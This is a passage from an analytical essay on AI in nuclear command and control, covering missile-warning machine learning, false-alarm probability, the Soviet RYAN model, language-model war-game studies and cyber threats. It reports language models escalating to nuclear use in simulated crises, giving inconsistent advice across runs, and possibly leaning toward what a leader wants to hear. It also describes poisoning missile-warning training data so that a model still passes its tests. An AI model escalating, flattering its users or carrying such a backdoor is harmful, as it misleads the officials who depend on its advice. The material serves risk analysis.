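Data can also cross from conventional to nuclear systems without an attack. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services and with allies. Its strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI would mainly serve the second by organizing and analysing incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. In 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress.

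Suppose the military approves an AI program that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images so that aircraft can attack them with conventional bombs. Some of the launchers can carry nuclear missiles. In a crisis, the program reports that many launchers have left their bases, and the report enters the picture of enemy forces that conventional and nuclear commands share. Analysts at Strategic Command use that picture to judge whether a nuclear attack is coming. AI then affects nuclear command although no one decided to put it there, and the people who approved the program considered only the consequences of a mistake in a conventional strike, perhaps a wasted flight.

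In a 2024 speech, Cotton said that better AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). But he also asked for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Shanahan has warned that small errors can have disproportionate effects once many connected systems use AI models.

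The New Republic reports that Ambient, a product of the company Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The total probably mixes easy predictions with hard ones, so it doesn't show how often a warning of nuclear preparations would be right. Rhombus says its software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. There is no public evidence that Ambient's predictions have been used in an American nuclear decision.

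The same concern applies to networks with no nuclear role. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), which the British Foreign Office commissioned, covers only non-nuclear command. The project's summary, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, reports gains in resilience and coordination, but also more openings for attack and a greater risk of miscalculation in a crisis. It calls the present balance "potentially destabilising".

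One partial remedy would be to approve a tool for a particular use and test it again before its output can support a nuclear assessment. Each report could also carry a label naming the software that produced it and the purpose for which engineers tested that software, so that officers at Strategic Command would know which reports to check against the original images. The label would have to stay attached when CJADC2 combined the report with data from other sources.

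## Machine learning for missile warning and attack assessment

The US Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article for the command that buys the satellites. Much of missile warning therefore consists of discarding signals, and the public evidence of machine learning is strongest for this task.

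Mishra and Reiner describe today's early-warning software as rule-based: it identifies a launch and its trajectory, and people then validate the result. That may be changing. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted the FORGE programme's new software for processing data from its infrared satellites. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said it was making the system much more sensitive. Space Operations Command, which uses the software, described it as faster, more accurate and more automated when announcing the delivery, but did not mention AI. SciTec did not say which steps use learned patterns and which use fixed rules.

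### From pixels to tracks

A missile's exhaust, seen from a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, is a bright spot a few pixels wide at most. The standard fixed method flags any pixel much brighter than the sensor's random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations lets through about one noise reading in a million. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models a detector with this threshold. The plume of an intercontinental missile is about 780,000 times stronger than the noise, so detection is practically certain. Even the warm airframe of an SR-71 spy plane, at 7.8 times the noise, would cross the threshold 99.9 per cent of the time.

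Machine learning can add very little to finding a large rocket against a quiet background. But this calculation includes only the sensor's own noise, and real scenes also contain sunlit clouds and fires. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million per pixel would produce an average of one false detection in every image from a million-pixel sensor.

Learned detectors train on images in which someone has marked the targets. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1,035 papers and finds that deep learning now accounts for about 64 per cent of the methods. At least 70 per cent of the publications come from Chinese laboratories. The survey nevertheless concludes that no algorithm handles all the main difficulties at once.

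*SANet* (2026) compares a new detector of that name with other learned methods and with traditional ones. The learned methods raised fewer false alarms than the traditional ones in most of its example scenes. In one cluttered scene, however, every learned detector except SANet and one other raised false alarms, and that other detector raised many in the next scene. SANet's own designers ran the comparison. Some researchers combine the two approaches by building a mathematical model of the background into a learned network, as in *Lightweight Deep Unfolding Networks with Enhanced Robustness for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025).

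The software then links detections in successive images into a track. If an object is too faint to cross the threshold in any single image, the software can add several images together along a possible path. Nine images multiply the signal by nine but random noise only by three, so an object at twice the noise level rises to:

2 × 9 ÷ 3 = 6 times the noise

That clears the threshold only if the software has tried the right path among a great many. A trained network can pick out likely motion without trying every path. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) tests such a network on very faint moving infrared targets and on space debris, using synthetic and real images. For radio signals, *Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) discusses a method that needs labels for only some of its training examples.

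Objects that fly close together also pose a difficulty because their images blur into one spot. Bouwmans and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the software must work out how many objects the spot contains and where each one is. The count could determine whether a president is told of one warhead or several.

### What the object is and where it will land

The best-documented machine-learning classifier in American missile warning is Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks. It uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to judge whether a track is a real missile event. According to Sodders, a trial on more than 100,000 tracks showed that the filter could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At 6,500 events a month, that would leave about 1,300. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the need for such filtering is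 growing because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

The filter passed every real event in the trial, but the trial may have included too few to show that it rarely loses one. If the 100,000 tracks had the same mix as everyday operations, about 83 of them were real. A filter that loses 3.5 per cent of real events would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 83. The sample may have included more real events, but Sodders does not give the number. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the filter was due to enter use in 2025. Space Operations Command did not mention the filter when it announced the FORGE delivery that September.

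A classifier can also identify a rocket correctly and still miss the attack. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) discusses weapons that enter orbit and then brake to fall on a target. An attacker could launch them on ordinary space rockets, into orbits it has used for satellites before. American sensors would detect the launch, but if officers took it for a satellite, their first warning would come when the weapon fired its engine to leave orbit. A classifier trained on past launches would probably label this a satellite launch with high confidence, since every similar launch in its training data had been one. The disguise could delay the attack, because the weapons may have to wait up to a day for their orbits to pass over the targets together.

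Predicting where a ballistic missile will land needs little help from machine learning, because the existing equations are reliable. Gliders are harder. Suppose one turns steadily to the side with half the acceleration of gravity. After five minutes its distance from the original course is roughly:

½ × 4.9 × 300² ≈ 220,000 metres, or 220 kilometres

Papers such as *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) apply neural networks to predicting a hypersonic glider's path. A network can learn which manoeuvres are usual, which should narrow the range of likely targets, but it has no information about a programmed turn that the glider has not yet begun.

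### Merging the sensors

In a fixed-rule system, software checks whether tracks from different sensors could belong to the same object. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that preset thresholds determine how far an alert escalates, and that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams give their first assessment with satellite data alone, so the two-system rule probably applies to a later or higher level of alert.

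Machine learning could merge far more kinds of data. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software should deliver results within five seconds, and preferably two, produce "confidence-scored alerts" and explain where its data came from. People might check each alert, supervise the software or leave it fully automated. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. The request does not mention nuclear warning, but as with the military's other shared networks, the software's output could reach nuclear warning systems.

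### Learning from an attack that has never happened

A classifier needs examples of what it must recognize, and civil satellites have plenty for some tasks. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes learned fire detectors of less than a megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite. Burning pixels are extremely rare in its images, but fires are common enough for researchers to test the software on real ones. Missile warning software can also be trained on data from real missile tests and space launches, but no recording exists of hundreds of missiles attacking a nuclear-armed state.

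Engineers can use simulation to supply missing training data, and the Defense Innovation Unit lists the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage for bidders. But a simulated attack contains only the missiles, decoys and weather that its programmers expected, an objection Parnas raised to missile-defence software in 1985. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

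In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors perform on unfamiliar images. They trained 14 learned detectors separately on each of three collections of infrared images, then tested them on all three. All the results in the table are for MSHNet, one of the better detectors, tested on the IRSTD1k collection.

| Training images | Targets found | False-alarm pixels per million |
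|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k | 93% | 11.5 |
| SIRST | 89% | 44.5 |
| NUDT, with synthetic targets | 90% | 104.7 |

The detector still found most of the targets, but its false alarms covered up to nine times as much of the image. Training another detector, ACM, on images from SIRST raised its false alarms from 95 to 1,784 pixels per million. None of these datasets represents a nuclear attack seen from orbit, and the Space Force has better data than university laboratories. But these datasets probably differ from each other much less than a nuclear war would differ from peacetime launches.

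### What one alarm means

Even an excellent detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. After one alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent

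In 100 million periods there would be about 1,000 attacks, 990 of them detected, and about 100,000 false alarms. Now suppose a second sensor with the same rates also raises an alarm, and that its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would be wrong together in only one quiet period in a million:

(0.00001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 91 per cent

This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, and it depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both are wrong in about one quiet period in 2,000, and the chance that an alarm from both means a real attack is only about 2 per cent. Even if it repeats just one false alarm in a hundred, that chance is 47 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if the false alarms are independent.

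The prior probability of an attack, meaning how likely one was before any alarm, matters just as much. Nobody knows its value, but it is higher in a crisis.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors that share half their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

During a war, a signal that officers could safely dismiss in an ordinary week would thus be strong evidence of an attack, even though the sensor had not changed. This is dangerous because the prior is then a guess by frightened people. A leader who puts it at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will treat a false alarm as near-proof of an attack. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, with more missile tests and more aircraft in the air. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a tenfold rise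 in the false-alarm rate would reduce the chance that a single alarm meant a real attack from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

Software that reports a confidence score has a prior built into it, usually without saying so. Engineers often give a classifier equal numbers of rare and ordinary cases so that it has enough examples of the rare kind. For the sensor above, this would produce a score of:

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 99.9 per cent

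The score would be correct for the training data but about a hundred times too high for an ordinary day. Engineers can correct for this only if they know how often attacks happen. The software could instead report that the signal is 990 times more likely during an attack than without one, and leave estimating the prior probability of an attack to people who understand the political situation. A president with minutes to decide might find this ratio harder to use than a percentage.

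A score is calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten events with a score of 90 per cent turn out to be real. Very high scores are hard to check even for ordinary launches. To show with 95 per cent confidence that alerts are wrong less than once in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 alerts in a row without an error. Sodders's figures imply about 65 real events a year, so this would take about 46 years. If the score is instead the probability that a launch is a nuclear attack, there are no positive cases to check it against.

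### When one model processes both sensors

Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, but using one model to interpret data from both can remove much of their independence. The model might learn from simulations that a bright plume is normally followed by a certain kind of radar track. After a false infrared detection, it could then interpret an ambiguous radar return as that track. Officers would see two sensors in agreement, although the second result came partly from the first. In the example above, the probability of a real attack would be closer to 2 per cent than to 91.

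Merging raw data may reveal a missile that separate processing would miss, because two signals that are each too weak to cross the detection threshold may be strong enough together. This could be useful for detecting faint objects such as cruise missiles, or for guiding interceptors. It is a poor reason to give up separate confirmation of a large attack, because the plumes of hundreds of ballistic missiles would be bright.

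Each sensor's data can be filtered better without a shared model. A learned filter might remove 80 per cent of false alarms without losing real attacks, as Northrop Grumman's did with false tracks in its trial.

| Arrangement, with a prior of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack after the alarm or alarms |
|---|---|
| One sensor, filtered | 5% |
| Two independent sensors, unfiltered | 91% |
| Two sensors with separate filters, errors still independent | 99.6% |
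| Two sensors with a shared filter, half of the remaining errors shared | 9% |

The shared filter produces far fewer false alarms at each sensor than the old equipment, but agreement between satellite and radar is much weaker evidence of an attack. A better design would train separate models for satellites and radars, on different data if possible, and show officers both results before any combined score. Engineers could also test a merged system for shared errors by pairing recorded satellite false alarms with radar data from quiet periods and counting how often the software reports that the radar has confirmed an attack.

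Agreement between two independent sensors does not establish hostile intent. Both would correctly detect a research rocket or a missile test, so the second sensor would not prevent either launch from being mistaken for an attack.

### Would better discrimination have prevented past alarms?

Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and using AI to detect when a sensor is behaving strangely. The best example in favour of this approach is the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, when sunlight reflected off clouds was mistaken for missile launches. A rocket plume changes in brightness and position as the missile climbs and its stages burn out, and reflected sunlight is unlikely to match that pattern closely for several minutes. A classifier trained on enough examples of both might have rejected the signal before it reached Stanislav Petrov,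 the duty officer.

Simpler checks would have been enough for the computer faults of 1979 and 1980. But if better filtering cut the number of false tracks to a fifth, officers could spend more time on each one that remained.

A learned filter is most useful against problems that have occurred before, so the case for one is weaker for new kinds of false alarm, such as the moon alarm of 1960 and perhaps the 1983 alarm. The filter might remove most routine false alarms and leave a few strange ones, which officers would handle with less practice and perhaps more trust in the machine.

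### Warning before launch

Some software looks for signs that a state is preparing to fire, such as missile launchers leaving their bases or unusual activity at a storage site. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025), for instance, looks for unusual satellite behaviour ahead of military action. Such warning could come days before a launch instead of minutes after it, leaving time for diplomacy or for moving bombers and submarines to safety. The KGB's computer model of the early 1980s had a similar purpose.

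The New Republic reports that Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, credited the company Rhombus Power with predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security agencies did. McChrystal advises the company, and the US government had also warned publicly of an invasion. Predicting an invasion is also easier than predicting a nuclear attack, because a large army takes weeks to assemble, satellites can observe it, and there are earlier invasions to learn from.

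Rhombus's overall accuracy of 78 per cent in 2023 would be far too low for nuclear warning. Suppose a program detects 78 per cent of real preparations for a nuclear attack, wrongly reports them in 22 per cent of other crises, and one crisis in 1,000 involves such preparations. When the program gives a warning, the chance that it is right is:

(0.001 × 0.78) ÷ (0.001 × 0.78 + 0.999 × 0.22) ≈ 0.35 per cent

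Developers of software that predicts attacks would struggle to show that a new version was better. Operators learn within half an hour that a launch warning was false, because no warheads arrive. But if software predicts an attack and none comes, the software may have been wrong, or the enemy may have changed its plans, perhaps because it noticed the response. Developers therefore cannot tell how to label the case for retraining. The physical evidence is also ambiguous, because a state disperses its launchers both when it fears an attack and when it plans one.

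It is also harder to check intelligence against a second source than to confirm that a missile is in flight. An analyst may order a satellite image because of an intelligence report, then interpret an intercepted message in the light of both. Software that combines the three could treat them as independent evidence and count the same suspicion three times. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

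The consequences of an error depend on how leaders respond to the prediction. If they order more satellite images or telephone the other government, a mistake does little harm and may be discovered. If they raise the alert level of their own forces, the other side may respond by dispersing its launchers, which the software would then report as further evidence of an attack. The worst response would be a strike to destroy the missiles before launch, because it could start a war over a false prediction.

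## Computer advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

In 1979 the Soviet Union began using a computer model to assess its position relative to the United States, and by 1981 Soviet leaders were receiving the results. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the balance between the two countries had become too complicated to judge without a computer. The fullest account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015 with passages blacked out. The model was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and the KGB gave the same name to the worldwide search for signs of such an attack that it began in 1981.

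### A score for the Soviet Union

The model contained 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. Its designers reportedly chose the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data current, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which was always set at 100.

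| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: the KGB and the military would tell leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured power and contained no direct evidence of what American leaders intended. KGB analysts could treat it as a warning only because they assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. If they were wrong, a falling score mainly reflected a weak Soviet economy.

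The result also depended on the weights. Suppose that Soviet military power was 70 per cent of the American level and economic power 20 per cent. With equal weights the score is:

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45

If the economy counts for 60 per cent instead of 50, the score falls to 40, the critical threshold, although nothing in the world has changed. These figures are invented, but any model of this kind has the same weakness. Few Politburo members could have examined 40,000 weights.

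One sentence in the review states that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of falling below 40. The surrounding text is blacked out, so readers cannot tell who made this claim or how reliable they were. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not establish how much it influenced the Politburo, which reportedly received its results every month. The board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, reports that the KGB estimated by computer in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. A few months later the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

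KGB stations abroad then received lists of signs to look for, such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the movements of senior officials. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 signs, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, in which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer present documents from East German intelligence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and that Moscow was alarmed by the reports and asked for more. Yuri Shvets, another former KGB officer, said that RYAN reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

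It is unclear how far these reports affected the computer's score. The reporting was itself flawed because a rise in alarming reports could simply mean that Moscow had asked for them. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, doubted that the Soviet computer plans would work and wanted analysts to keep asking whether the signs amounted to a real crisis.

### What a leader could check

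A language model could take over much more of an adviser's work than RYAN did. It could summarize intelligence, estimate what an opponent intends, draft and rank options, and simulate the opponent's reply to each. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, give the example of a staff officer who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. They also warn that such models invent facts and leave things out.

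A president facing a missile attack might have about seven minutes to decide how to respond. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read 1,750 words, or about four pages, if the president speaks to no one.

| Task | What the leader could check in minutes | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize intelligence | The original source for one or two decisive claims | Whether the summary left out an important report |
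| Estimate intentions | Whether another explanation fits the same facts | Whether the estimate is right, since there are few nuclear crises to test the tool on |
| Generate and rank options | Whether the list includes waiting | Whether the forces can carry out each option, whether it is legal, and why the tool ranked it where it did |
| Simulate responses | Whether a second run gives the same answer | Whether the simulated opponent behaves like the real one |

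Omissions in the tool's advice are the hardest to catch, because the leader would have to know what was missing. The simplest way to check the other leader's intentions is by telephone, which does not require the tool.

### Payne's simulated crises

In the best-known test of how language models handle a nuclear crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions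 but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

The most quoted result is that "tactical nuclear use" occurred in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. This figure counts games in which at least one side reached 450 on Payne's scale, the level of a limited nuclear strike. But two of the actions above that level, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, so a game could be counted without a nuclear explosion. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if they were made in three separate games in which nobody used one later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, would still have included nuclear use. Separately, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95 per cent of the games.

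All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario where players were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

The rules rewarded escalation more generally. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. But the rules don't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. The deadline games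 also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a tool that seems cautious when tested without a deadline might not be cautious in a seven-minute emergency.

The games also tested how well the models could predict an opponent's moves. Forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move between 51 and 66 per cent of the time. That is a generous standard, because broad economic sanctions (30) and a full-scale conventional assault (80) are only 50 points apart. Between 6 and 11 per cent of forecasts were too low by 200 points or more. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

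### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which models gave advice instead of playing a game. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country receiving the advice and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

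In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using it. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

These results look far more reassuring than Payne's, but part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Payne counted whole games, which had an average of about 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

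1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

The reward for escalation in Payne's rules could account for much of the remaining gap.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it is not necessarily bias.

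### Can users make the models more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter think that users can control much of a language model's tendency to escalate. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat an earlier war game in which eight simulated countries interact for 14 days. They tried adding short instructions and lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and ran each version ten times.

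| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear actions to zero, but the ten original runs had included only about six. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is limited evidence for that. Their study also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so its results don't show whether the countries exercised good restraint or gave way too easily. Instructions can also make models recommend nuclear use more often. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival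 and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

A low temperature setting makes a model's answers more consistent, but it can just as easily make the model repeat the same mistake. It would also hide disagreement between runs that might have led a user to distrust the answer.

### From simulated play to real advice

Simulations are good at exposing faults, such as advice that changes when someone repeats the question or adds a deadline. Users should know about such faults before a crisis. But the percentages do not predict how often a real leader would use nuclear weapons. Payne's models played leaders rather than advising them, and the benchmark offered a fixed list of answers. In a small follow-up test that let models reject the list, they did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers.

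None of the three studies compared the models with people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. The most useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI tool and compare their decisions. Until someone does this, there is evidence of what models recommend, but little of what leaders would do with the recommendations.

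### Could the advice still help?

Such tools could give leaders more choices. Staff under pressure may settle on a few familiar plans, while software can quickly draft many, including combinations of diplomacy and military pressure. In the benchmark's follow-up test, models that rejected the list often suggested such combinations. A leader with seven minutes to decide would have little use for a long list of plans, but many crises last longer. According to Payne, the recorded meetings of President Kennedy and his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis total 43 hours. With that much time, officials could check a tool's sources and discard its bad ideas.

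A tool could also slow escalation by prompting leaders to consider how the other side might interpret each move. Elbaum and Panter's results give this some support. The tool's speed could counteract this effect, though, if leaders used the time saved to act sooner instead of thinking longer.

The best case for these tools is as a check on a leader's mistakes. After the war scare of 1983, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized American analysts for settling on one explanation, that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. It wanted them to set out several explanations, each with a probability and the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the fear is propaganda and a 30 per cent chance that it is real. Ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, and taking propaganda seriously would do 10:

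ignore the fear: 0.3 × 100 = 30

take it seriously: 0.7 × 10 = 7

It is safer to take the fear seriously even though it is probably propaganda. A language model could draft such a comparison quickly, without a human adviser's worry that a result the leader dislikes could harm their career.

A model's advice may still lean toward what the leader wants to hear. Companies train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. None of the three studies tested whether a model changes its nuclear advice to match the views of the person asking. A leader who asks how to punish an attack will probably get a list of punishments. One remedy is for a staff member to ask the question without revealing what the leader prefers.

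False precision is harder to fix. A tool might report a 72 per cent chance that an opponent will back down, but as with the RYAN score, the number could depend on assumptions that the leader never sees. Running the tool several times and reporting the range would show some of the uncertainty but would not reveal an error common to every run.

Then there is the danger that all the advisers consult the same model. Suppose five advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is:

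0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 99 per cent

If all five are repeating one model's answer, the figure is still 70 per cent, but the leader would see the same agreement either way. Using different models would help, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the benchmark gave significantly different patterns of advice on escalation. But the leader might then have to settle a disagreement between models. Doing so is useful when a crisis lasts for days, but it may be impossible when there are only minutes to decide.

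## Cyber intrusion, spoofed sensors and fabricated media

The false warnings of 1979 to 1995 came from faults and accidents, and officers usually exposed them by comparing them with other information. An enemy who wanted to mislead a nuclear command would try to make the false information agree with everything else. The enemy could break into the network and change the data, or spoof a sensor by giving it something false to detect, without entering the network. The enemy could also use a fabricated report to mislead the leader, or the advisers, journalists and voters around the leader.

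### Inside the network

In 1980 a fault put false missile counts into NORAD's messages. An intruder could do the same on purpose, suppress a real warning or delay a launch order. Keeping the network separate from the internet helps, but engineers still have to bring in spare parts, software updates and new data, any of which an attacker could have tampered with.

Most public reviews of American cybersecurity cover systems close to nuclear command, not NC3 itself. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported on tests of weapons under development. Testers using "relatively simple tools and techniques" took control of systems and worked largely undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). The officials in charge had believed these systems were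 secure, so their confidence in a system is weak evidence that it is safe.

Suppliers are another weak point. GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which produces American warheads, had little assurance that subcontractors protected sensitive information. An attacker could target the computers inside a weapon. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* describes one in a gravity bomb, an electronic control unit that manages the detonation. A GAO official explained in an interview that an attacker could also reach a weapon indirectly, through the machines that make it. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a recent audit of critical Air Force sites found progress, but also high-risk weaknesses that remained because of staff shortages and poor communication.

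The most relevant reviews are not public. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) began in January and covers high-risk NC3 systems, but the office has published no findings. Its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) is classified, with no redacted version available. Outsiders know that weaknesses are common in neighbouring systems, but without these reviews they do not know how many exist in NC3.

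The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews that account for AI. It warns that earlier reviews may have relied on outdated assumptions, for example that systems behave largely as designed.

### Poisoned data and automated defence

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a model's behaviour by altering its training data, without touching the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, describes this risk as still high because models are so hard to examine.

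Missile-warning models are especially exposed to poisoned training data because real launches are rare. If a collection of 100,000 tracks contains 83 real launches, mislabelling 40 of those launches alters 0.04 per cent of the data but almost half of the real examples. A poisoned model might pass every test if it failed only on inputs with a feature that the testers had no reason to try. The supplier may not know about the problem either, if it built the model on top of someone else's model. Engineers can reduce the risk by recording where each example came from and by testing the model on trusted data kept separate from the training set.

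AI can also help defenders. Software that has learned a network's normal traffic can detect unusual activity that no written rule covers, and the workshop's participants thought AI could help verify identities and signals. But traffic would change sharply in a crisis, and the software might flag genuine orders. If it only alerts an operator, a false alarm takes up some of the operator's attention, whereas software that cuts off suspicious links by itself could block a lawful launch order or an order to stop.

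### Spying or preparing to attack?

Spies and saboteurs both begin by getting into a network, learning how it fits together and trying to stay hidden. The spy then copies data, while the saboteur alters or disables something, so a victim who discovers the intruder before this stage has little evidence of the intruder's purpose. A spy can also often switch to sabotage later.

As with an attack on shared satellites, the discovery is therefore only weak evidence that a nuclear strike is coming, but it may make leaders doubt that their own launch orders would get through.

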